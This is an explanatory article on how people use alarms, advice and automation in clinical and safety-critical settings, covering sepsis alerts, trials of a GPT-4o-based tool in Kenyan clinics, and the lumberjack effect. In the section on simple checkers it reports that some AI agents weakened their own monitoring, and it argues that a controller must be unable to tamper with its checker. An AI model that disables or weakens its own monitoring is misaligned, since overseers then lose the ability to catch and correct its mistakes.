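| | Orders | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 90 | 10 |
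| Safe | 99,900 | 4,995 | 94,905 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 | 94,915 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are real, so doctors would see about 55 false alarms for every real one. Reducing false alarms would help much more than improving detection. Catching all 100 dangerous orders would raise the share of real alarms only to 2%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% instead would raise it to 15%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

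As the last column shows, about 1 in 9,500 of the orders the model doesn't flag is dangerous, compared with 1 in 1,000 orders without the model. A doctor who rechecks unflagged orders will therefore find almost no dangerous ones, and has a fairly good reason to stop checking.

A designer can cut false alarms by making the model flag only the most extreme doses, but it will then miss more of the less extreme errors. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers in most safety-related workplaces instead set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation so as to miss as little as possible, and most of the alarms then turn out to be false. This makes sense if a false alarm takes a minute to check and a miss can be fatal, but less so if each false alarm also makes people slower to respond to the next real one.

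### Ignoring alarms and trusting silence

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means not checking for problems while it is silent. In theory the two have separate causes. Compliance should depend on how often an alarm is real, and reliance on how often silence means that nothing is wrong.

The best-known experiment on reliance is *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999) by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced when a gauge or the map required a response. The experimenters warned this group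 that the aid could fail but the instruments were always right.

On six occasions the aid failed to give a prompt when it should have. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, compared with 3% for students without it. The aid also gave six false prompts, which students followed about 65% of the time even though the instruments showed the prompts were wrong.

But the aid raised the total score. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, gives an average of 88.7 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.7 without it. People with the aid made about 11 more correct responses on events it announced properly, about 2 fewer on events it missed and about 4 fewer on its false prompts. If the events the aid misses are also the deadliest, 11 more correct responses to routine events would not make up for the losses.

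Skitka also tried several remedies with 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Working in pairs did not reduce the number of silent events they missed, and neither did an instruction to verify every prompt or the word "Verify" on the screen. Teaching students about both kinds of error made them follow fewer false prompts, but they missed just as many silent events. This is not very surprising, since a false prompt at least gives people something to question.

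Professionals behave in much the same way. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, found that experts as well as beginners became complacent, mainly when several tasks competed for their attention, and that simple practice did not cure it. In experiments on detecting rare cancers, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that people relied too much on a computer's marks. The marks greatly reduced misses only when the tumour was inside one.

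The clearest attempt to separate compliance from reliance is *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley. They had 32 students track a drifting target with a joystick while watching for faults on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A fault occurred in half of the trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that caught every fault but sounded in 32 of the 40 trials with no fault. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

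Students whose alarm often missed faults still responded to it in 0.37 seconds, as quickly as those with a perfect alarm. But they had stopped trusting that silence meant no fault, so they kept checking the gauge, and their tracking suffered. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real fault, compared with 0.91 seconds for students with no alarm.

False alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory did not predict. The alarm that gave them never missed a fault, so its silence always meant there was no fault. Students using it still kept checking the gauge, and they tracked the target worse than students with a perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as unreliable.

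Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found the same asymmetry with a system that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". When a quarter of the red cues were wrong, students gave the green cues no weight, although 90% of them were right. Making the green cues less reliable did not change how students responded to red ones.

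In all four versions of this experiment, students would have done better by just following the cues. This supports letting such a system decide by itself, at least when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, as they were here but seldom are in hospitals.

Both experiments probably understate how readily people ignore alarms at work, because half of the trials contained a real problem. Even the worst alarm Dixon's team tested was right 56% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the insulin monitor. But studies of drivers give mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that people ignored warnings whether or not the system was fairly reliable. It also cites an experiment in which false alarms helped, because drivers who ignored the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

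### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics improve the odds of survival, but the first signs are easy to overlook among hundreds of temperatures, pulse readings and blood tests. Many hospitals therefore use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when sepsis seems likely.

Many hospitals adopted an early sepsis model from Epic, a US company that supplies medical-record software, before outsiders had tested it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that an independent validation found that the model detected 33% of cases and that 12% of its alerts were real. Staff therefore had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. In that validation, at the University of Michigan's hospitals, Wong and colleagues (2021) found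 sepsis in about 7% of hospital stays. The model flagged about 17% of patients without sepsis. With these figures, the formula above gives about 13% real alerts, close to the measured 12%. Epic released a revised model in 2022.

Later systems have done better. Adams and colleagues evaluated the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) on more than 590,000 patient encounters. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded to an alert within three hours than when they did not, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

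Every patient in this comparison had an alert, and the groups differed in how fast staff responded, so the result doesn't show the effect of the alert itself. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, rates the study at serious risk of bias for this reason. Staff may respond sooner to patients who are obviously ill, or on shifts with more nurses, and both affect who survives. The review also describes a hospital that compared deaths before and after it introduced a different sepsis model. Deaths were 17% lower than the researchers would have expected after allowing for the mix of patients, the season and longer trends. This method avoids comparing fast responders with slow ones, but anything else the hospital changed at the same time could have contributed.

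There is less randomised evidence. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of alerts in emergency care, describes a trial at one hospital in Thailand. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. The trial shows that an alert can make staff treat patients sooner. It is still uncertain how many lives this saves, because the 2026 review found no randomised evidence on deaths.

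### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year medical diploma and usually works without a doctor in the room. Penda built a monitor called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o language model to check the officer's notes during the visit and return a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow marks a moderate concern, which the officer can view or ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes the decision.

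NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the officer who saw him, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert about his raised heart rate prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a sign of a congenital defect that a specialist later confirmed. Njeri finds the tool's recommendations useful about half the time.

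#### The first study

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. (The paper's two groups add up to 39,579. The higher total seems to come from miswriting 20,589 visits with the tool as 20,859.) Penda had randomly chosen half of its officers to use the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had it, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

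Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms. Korom and colleagues also report the number of visits needed to prevent one error, which implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49%, so errors were still very common with the tool.

The results depended heavily on how officers responded to the alerts. In the first month, officers left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as the comparison group, for whom the tool ran without showing its alerts. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) explains that officers often ignored red alerts because they did not realise how important the alerts were. Penda then coached the officers, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help, and showed each officer how they ranked against their peers. The share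 of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while the comparison group's share stayed near 40%.

During that first month, diagnostic errors were 6% lower with the tool and treatment errors 4% lower, differences that could be due to chance. The 16% and 13% reductions come from the period when the group using the tool also received coaching and the comparison group did not. They reflect the combined effect of the tool and the coaching, and the study cannot show how much coaching alone would have achieved.

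The physicians also saw only the notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, partly because it prompted them for missing details. An officer who asked the right question but didn't record the answer would have looked worse than one who recorded it. This probably inflated the 32% reduction in history-taking errors more than the figures for treatment. The physicians often disagreed with each other, but this would tend to make the difference between the groups look smaller. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians and helped with the analysis.

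The notes also give an idea of the tool's misses. The physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where its final treatment rating was green. Some of these may be cases where the physician's standard was stricter than the model's, but an officer would be unwise to treat green as proof that a plan is sound. Where the final rating was red, the physicians found an error in 68% of visits. The share of correct alarms was far higher than for the sepsis model, largely because errors were so common.

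Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Two patients died in cases that Penda reviewed. One was a young adult with chest pain. The tool raised several red alerts, but the officer did not have access to it and nobody could see them. The other was an infant whose officer had the tool. It recommended oxygen and a further check of the baby's breathing, but the officer may not have seen the alerts, because they did not appear reliably in the first weeks.

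#### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025, and followed patients for 14 days. They defined treatment failure as a patient coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

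Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect.

The raw figures slightly favour working without the tool, while the adjusted ones favour using it, probably because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics. NPR reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures", but that figure applies only to the adjusted odds.

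The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, since its estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. It cannot rule out a small benefit, because the researchers designed it to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial also cannot rule out rare harms, because only 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital, too few to compare.

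The notes improved again. A panel of Kenyan family doctors was more likely to approve the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had the tool. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. But officers fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts and partly followed 57.3%. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases. Since most of the advice was good, officers probably did too little about it more often than they did too much. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it is closer to ordinary use than the coached part of the first study.

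These results conflict less than they appear to, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the officer writes. A monitor can therefore correct many errors without changing what happens in the next 14 days. It may also prevent harm that comes much later. If Njeri had sent the boy with the heart defect home and his fever had passed, he might well have counted as a success.

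AI Consult raises alerts and also recommends what to do, so it can introduce errors, like any adviser. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier version of the tool in 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115, and 67 of these ended up in the officer's final notes. In 118 records, the tool led the officer to remove a risk from the original notes. The benefit was larger than the harm, but not by much. Officers adopted more than half of the harmful recommendations, although they left 62% of all notes unchanged. Penda's own audit of 100 records from that version had found nothing unsafe, so the reviewers in the 2026 study probably applied a stricter standard.

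### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying the doctor's error rate by the monitor's miss rate is valid only if the two fail independently, and often they don't. A common-cause failure occurs when two safeguards fail for the same reason, such as a wrong entry in a record that both use.

The model that controls the pump in the earlier example gets 20 doses in 1,000 wrong. If we add a checker that misses a tenth of wrong doses, and the two fail independently, 2 wrong doses get through. But if 5 of the 20 errors occur because the chart gives the wrong weight for the patient, and the checker reads the same chart, it will miss all 5 plus a tenth of the other 15, for a total of 6.5. Perfecting the checker's rules would only reduce the total to 5, and catching those 5 would require a separate check, such as weighing the patient again.

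AI Consult depends on shared data in this way, because it reads only what the officer types. Korom and colleagues describe three safety reports in which the tool could not have helped, because the officer had never entered the key detail or the patient had left early. The officers who most need a monitor may also write the least detailed notes.

A shared sensor has the same effect. If the dosing model and its checker use the same glucose sensor and it reads high, the model gives too much insulin and the checker approves the dose.

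A newer reason for systems to fail together is that they use the same or similar models. Two copies of one language model will tend to misread the same sentence, and models from different companies may have learned the same mistake from similar data. There was a hint of this in the first Kenyan study, where Korom and colleagues had two other OpenAI models rate the notes. By the models' ratings, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 19% and 22%, compared with 13% by the physicians' ratings. The paper explains that officers with the tool may have learned to write notes that language models rate highly. A hospital that used one model to improve its notes and a related model to grade them could therefore overestimate how much care had improved.

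### A simple checker for a complex controller

When engineers cannot fully verify a complex controller, their standard practice is to pair it with a much simpler checker that can overrule it. The checker must meet the stricter safety requirements because they rely on it to prevent accidents.

On the insulin pump, the model could propose any rate. A separate program of perhaps a few dozen lines would check the proposal against fixed rules. It might block any rate above 5 units per hour, stop the infusion when glucose falls below a set level, and limit how fast the rate can rise. If the proposal broke a rule, the pump would switch to a cautious rate that a doctor had set in advance, and an alarm would alert a nurse.

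The strict standard is much easier to meet with the simple program. To show with 95% confidence that the model gives a dangerous overdose less than once in a million doses, the hospital would need about 3 million test doses with no dangerous overdoses. But engineers can test a rule such as "never more than 5" on every value the pump accepts, or prove mathematically that the code enforces it. The model's makers can then make it as complicated as they like and update it often without anyone having to re-examine the simple program.

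The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission favour a similar approach. Their *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) suggests deploying "the simplest possible technology in conjunction with AI" so that unknown failures do not cause harm. The regulators also expect older principles to remain useful, including diversity (using different technologies for the same purpose) and separation (keeping safeguards apart so that one event cannot disable them all). A reactor with an AI controller might therefore keep a conventional shutdown system with its own sensors and wiring.

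The F-16's ground-collision system is a checker of this kind, and the complex controller it checks is a human pilot. Uber's test car in Tempe also had one, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off.

The controller must also be unable to tamper with the checker. This was easy to arrange when the controller was a fixed program, but AI agents can change files and settings on the computers they use. In 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. A limit built into the pump's hardware is safer than one in a file that the dosing model can edit.

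Simple rules catch only large errors. A limit of 5 units per hour stops the tenfold overdose of 10, but not a threefold overdose of 3. Lowering the limit to 2 would catch both, but would also block the correct dose for patients who need 4. The checker could allow for each patient's weight and kidney function, but every addition makes it more complex and more dependent on the records the model uses.

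The checker also needs a safe action to switch to. A car can usually slow down and stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Stopping an insulin pump protects a patient whose glucose is too low, but a patient with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin and can become dangerously ill within hours without it.

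## Experiments that compare the roles

The radiologists in Dratsch's study worked with a machine that advised them, and the students in Skitka's worked with one that monitored. The two studies can't show which role is safer, because the tasks, the people and the machines' error rates also differed. A fair comparison would keep the task the same and change only what the machine does. Psychologists have run experiments roughly like this since about 1990, mostly with conventional software. Newer trials compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone.

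### The four stages of automation

In 2000 the researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages. On the insulin ward they might look like this:

| Stage | Example | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software picks out the patients whose glucose is changing fastest | Monitoring (a filter) |
| Analysing it | Software predicts that a patient's glucose will be too low within an hour | Monitoring (an alarm) or advising |
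| Selecting an action | Software recommends 1 unit per hour | Advising |
| Carrying it out | Software sets the pump to 1 unit per hour | Acting |

Each stage can also be automated at different levels. When selecting an action, for example, software can list several doses, recommend one, or choose one and go ahead unless the doctor vetoes it.

The three roles don't correspond exactly to the four stages. An AI that acts usually covers all four. Advice can belong to either of two, since suggesting a mammogram rating is analysis and suggesting a dose is choosing an action. Monitoring fits least well, because the scheme has no stage for checking a decision that someone else has made. A model that checks a doctor's order, for example, starts after the doctor has gathered information, analysed it and chosen a dose. Experiments built on the four stages are therefore more informative about advising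 and acting than about monitoring.

### The lumberjack effect

Degree of automation combines stages and levels in one ranking. A system ranks higher if it reaches a later stage, works at a higher level within a stage, or both. The ranking can't order some pairs, such as a system that makes the whole diagnosis by itself and another that does little analysis but suggests a few treatments.

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that had each tried at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the team worked with ranks. Within each experiment they ranked the versions by degree of automation and again by results, and they treated two versions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Leaving ties aside, it is:

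tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an experiment tries three versions of the insulin software, and each step up in automation makes dosing significantly better. All three pairs are in the same order, so tau is 1. If each step makes dosing worse, tau is −1. These were the averages across the experiments:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
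|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

More automation tended to improve routine work. It also tended to reduce people's situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next) and to leave them less able to cope when the automation stopped. Wickens compared this to taller trees falling harder and named it the lumberjack effect.

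The averages measure how consistent the direction of the effects was, not how large they were, so a tau of 0.509 does not mean that performance improved by half. The two drawbacks are also less certain than the benefit. Their p-values come from one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed tests would double those p-values to about 0.06 and 0.10, both above the conventional limit of 0.05.

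A more important limitation is that, in the nine experiments behind the figure of −0.337, failure meant that the automation stopped working and people had to do the task by hand. The equivalent on the ward is a model that goes offline, leaving a doctor who has relied on it for months to work out a dose alone. That is dangerous, but in a different way from the slipped decimal point, where the model keeps running and looks normal. Onnasch and colleagues counted accepting wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, and combined it with questionnaires and other measures. None of the averages estimates how often a wrong output gets past a person.

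### Where the costs begin

Six of the experiments compared software that only analysed information with software that also helped select an action. In these, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, both much further from zero than in the full set. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay familiar with the situation when they choose the action themselves, and become far more vulnerable to a breakdown once a machine chooses for them.

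If so, the important distinction may be between forecasting and advising, not between advising and acting. Moving the insulin model from the pump to the doctor's screen would then not be enough, because the model would still recommend a dose. The hospital would have to limit the model to forecasting the patient's glucose and leave the doctor to work out the dose.

However, the figure of −0.90 is based on very little evidence. Judging by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin group that included Onnasch and Manzey.

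In one of the two experiments, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a part such as a valve broke, a student had to identify the fault, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. Some students did all of this unaided. Others had software that diagnosed the fault, software that also listed what to do, or software that did everything itself once the student confirmed the plan.

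When the software later broke down, problems appeared among students who had used the last version, which carried out the actions itself. In this experiment, breakdowns therefore began to cause problems one stage later than the threshold Onnasch and colleagues identified. Automation bias appeared with all three versions, so limiting the software to a diagnosis did not stop students from following a wrong one. Even the most automated version was still an adviser, because it waited for the student's approval before acting.

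In a second experiment, the same team studied why students followed wrong diagnoses. Some did not check all the readings they needed. Others saw readings that contradicted the software but discounted them, or looked at the readings without taking them in. Making information available would help only the students who had not checked.

Two older experiments that Manzey and colleagues review give better support for drawing a line before advice, because they tested wrong outputs rather than breakdowns. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. One version identified whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. Both versions helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid. The drop was larger with the version that made recommendations, even though the feel of the aircraft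 contradicted the aid. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in simulated military decisions, where wrong advice impaired decisions most when the software recommended one specific option.

Few experiments compare advising with acting, and the results conflict. In 2002 Lorenz and colleagues compared software that recommended repairs with software that made them unless the user vetoed it. People who had used the second version coped better when the software failed completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the veto had a time limit, so the two groups worked under different time pressure. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets for pilots, who either fired the weapon themselves or left that to the computer too. Pilots who kept control of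 the weapon responded faster on a monitoring task. Neither experiment shows how often a person would have stopped the machine from doing the wrong thing.

Some evidence on monitoring also comes from simulated air traffic control. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes two aids. One highlights pairs of aircraft that are converging at the same altitude, and the person must judge whether they will come too close and, if so, separate them. The other separates them itself by telling one aircraft to climb 1,000 feet, and logs this. In a 2025 experiment with similar aids, 192 people used one or both, and the automation failed once.

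When the aid failed, people who had only the highlighting aid missed the conflict 42 percentage points more often than people who had only the aid that separated aircraft. They had apparently relied on the highlighting to choose where to look, so they paid very little attention to a conflict that it missed. The lumberjack effect predicts the opposite result, because the highlighting aid did less than the other aid.

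When only the separating aid failed, people using both aids noticed the failure about 24 seconds sooner than those who had that aid alone, and missed it slightly less often. When both aids failed on the same conflict, people using both missed it 15 percentage points more often. A monitor can thus make an acting system easier to supervise, but it makes supervision harder if it fails in the same cases as the acting system.

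### Students and professionals

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that nearly all the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another, and made no significant difference in the other two.

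Only one of the four studies, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect. Two of the others were tiny, one with six participants and the other with three for each version of the software. Together, the four studies provide little evidence about whether professionals are immune.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that designers can use such rankings. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that tried to sort cockpit automation into fixed levels. Several gave up because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic thrust and other functions in many combinations that don't fall into a single order. A hospital that tried to rank software that recommends doses, raises alerts and blocks orders would have the same difficulty.

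*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports an experiment in which licensed nuclear operators worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator, with software that handled more or less of each procedure. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas under the lumberjack effect it would fall. Automation had no clear effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with a failure.

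Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the software never failed. Instead, a valve in the simulated plant stuck open, and software that helps crews follow a procedure might well help them deal with that. They also criticised measuring situation awareness by asking operators how important various readings were, because an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. There were only eight crews, and the operators reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased.

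The first of these points matters most for anyone asking what happens when an AI is wrong. The software did not give the crews wrong instructions; the stuck valve prevented it from moving to its next step. Automation often fails this way in practice, because something it depends on has failed.

Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios to address the small sample, and still found no effect on performance. In 2024, critics pointed out that every scenario had contained a stuck valve, so crews would have expected one after the first scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that crews still varied widely in whether and when they found the solution.

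Defenders of the lumberjack effect also point to accidents. One list covers 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and in more than half of them the pilots had lost track of what was happening. The list shows that this can happen to professionals, but it omits flights on which automation prevented an accident, so it can't show whether more automation makes flying more dangerous overall. In a later presentation for NASA, Wickens repeated the lumberjack prediction and added that people cope better with failures if the automation makes clear what it is doing.

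The dispute is still open, and AI has widened it. In *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, Pak (2026) points out that researchers established these effects with trained operators doing narrow tasks, whereas nearly a billion people, most of them untrained, now use generative AI for almost anything. Nobody knows whether the effects are stronger, weaker or different for them.

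### People alone, people with AI, and AI alone

AI researchers usually ask the simpler question of whether a person with AI makes better decisions than either would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In most of them, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision.

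On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The result depended on which of them that was. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. People who know the subject well are better at judging when to ignore the AI.

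A human reviewer therefore made the decisions worse in the first case and much better in the second. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, when language models were less capable than they are now. As AI outperforms its human reviewers at more tasks, more cases will probably resemble the hotel reviews.

A well-known early trial with a language model fits this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal references. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. After statistical adjustment, its score was 16 points higher than that of the doctors without it, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 points.

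One way to compare such trials is to ask how much of the AI's advantage its users gained:

share of the gap closed = (people with AI − people alone) / (AI alone − people alone)

For Goh's doctors this is 2/16, or about an eighth. The doctors had to decide what to ask the chatbot, and many had rarely used one, while the researchers had carefully refined the prompt they used for the model alone. The scoring also gave points for writing out the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a doctor with ten minutes may not do as thoroughly as a language model.

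In later trials, doctors using a model came closer to matching the model alone. In a 2025 trial by some of the same researchers, 92 doctors answered questions about how to manage patients, which is closer to selecting an action than to analysing information. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. Their scores were about the same as the model's alone.

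Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a system that gave its own diagnosis and then commented on where it and the doctor disagreed. The 70 clinicians in the trial scored 75% with ordinary references, 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion after theirs. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 90%, so working with it closed between half and two thirds of the gap between the clinicians' score with ordinary references and the AI's. Goh's doctors closed far less of the gap, probably because they had to know what to ask.

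Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied spoken consultations rather than written cases. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In about half, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, these included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. Neither figure differed significantly from the assistant's own accuracy. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

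This trial also has a baseline that most experiments on wrong advice lack, because the assistant ran even when doctors could not see its output. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 57% of consultations if the doctor could see it and in 40% if the doctor could not. The doctors and the AI often made the same mistake independently, perhaps because the patient's story was misleading. The 17-point difference is therefore a better estimate of the harm from seeing the advice than the full 57%, though even that difference could be due to chance. The 40% also makes human review less useful as a safeguard, since a doctor who would have made the same mistake alone is unlikely to catch it.

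The assistant helped most with the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by about 44 points, and seemed to lower accuracy slightly in the easiest quarter. But the researchers had defined a case as hard if doctors without the assistant got it wrong. Some of those doctors were unlucky, so the other group would probably have done better on these cases even without the assistant.

Experience does not always help people use advice well. In *Algorithm Augmented Work*, a study of staff resolving support requests, only those with moderate experience did significantly better with an algorithm than without it. The most experienced staff were best able to improve on the algorithm's advice but tended to reject it, because they felt more responsible for what might go wrong if they accepted it.

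### Breast screening

Breast screening has provided larger trials, with real patients. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images, so it both sorted the mammograms and helped radiologists read them.

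Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and almost the same share of women were called back but turned out not to have cancer. Finding more cancers does not always help, because some would never have caused harm. The team therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include tumours that the earlier screening missed. Gommers and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial makes it unlikely that AI led to many more missed cancers.

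This is much stronger evidence than scores on written cases, but it can't separate the roles, because no group in the trial had only the sorting or only the marks. The sorting may have helped by leaving radiologists more time for risky scans, or the marks may have shown them tumours they would have overlooked. Every mammogram also had at least one human reader, so the sorting could not keep a scan from being read.

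In another Swedish study, Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of about 55,600 women. If any of the three flagged a scan, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back. The scans that the two radiologists flagged led to 250 cancer diagnoses, those that the AI flagged led to 246, and those that the AI or one of the radiologists flagged led to 261. The AI was about as good as two radiologists at deciding which scans deserved discussion, but radiologists still made the final decision about every scan it flagged.

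Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied a rare case in which the same AI served as both a filter and an alarm. They followed about 463,000 women in Germany, some of whose radiologists used software that labelled low-risk scans as normal. The software also raised an alert when a radiologist had judged a scan normal but it had rated the scan highly suspicious. Radiologists using the software found about 18% more cancers. They accepted only about 1,100 of nearly 4,000 alerts, but those led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so some of the 18% difference may come from which scans they used it for. The 204 cancers are stronger evidence that the software helped, because in each case a radiologist had already judged the scan normal.

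### One model in all three roles

No experiment described here had one model act, advise and monitor on the same task. Everett and colleagues came closest, since the AI that gave its opinion second resembled a monitor. But it commented on every case, whereas a monitor is silent most of the time.

These trials did not test an acting AI either, even when the AI worked "alone". Goh's model read the write-up of a patient whom people had already examined and tested. The Spanish assistant received only the answers to questions that a doctor chose to ask. In terms of the four stages, people gathered the information and nobody carried out the decision. A model that controlled an insulin pump would have to handle a faulty glucose sensor, and its mistakes would affect a patient before anyone graded them.

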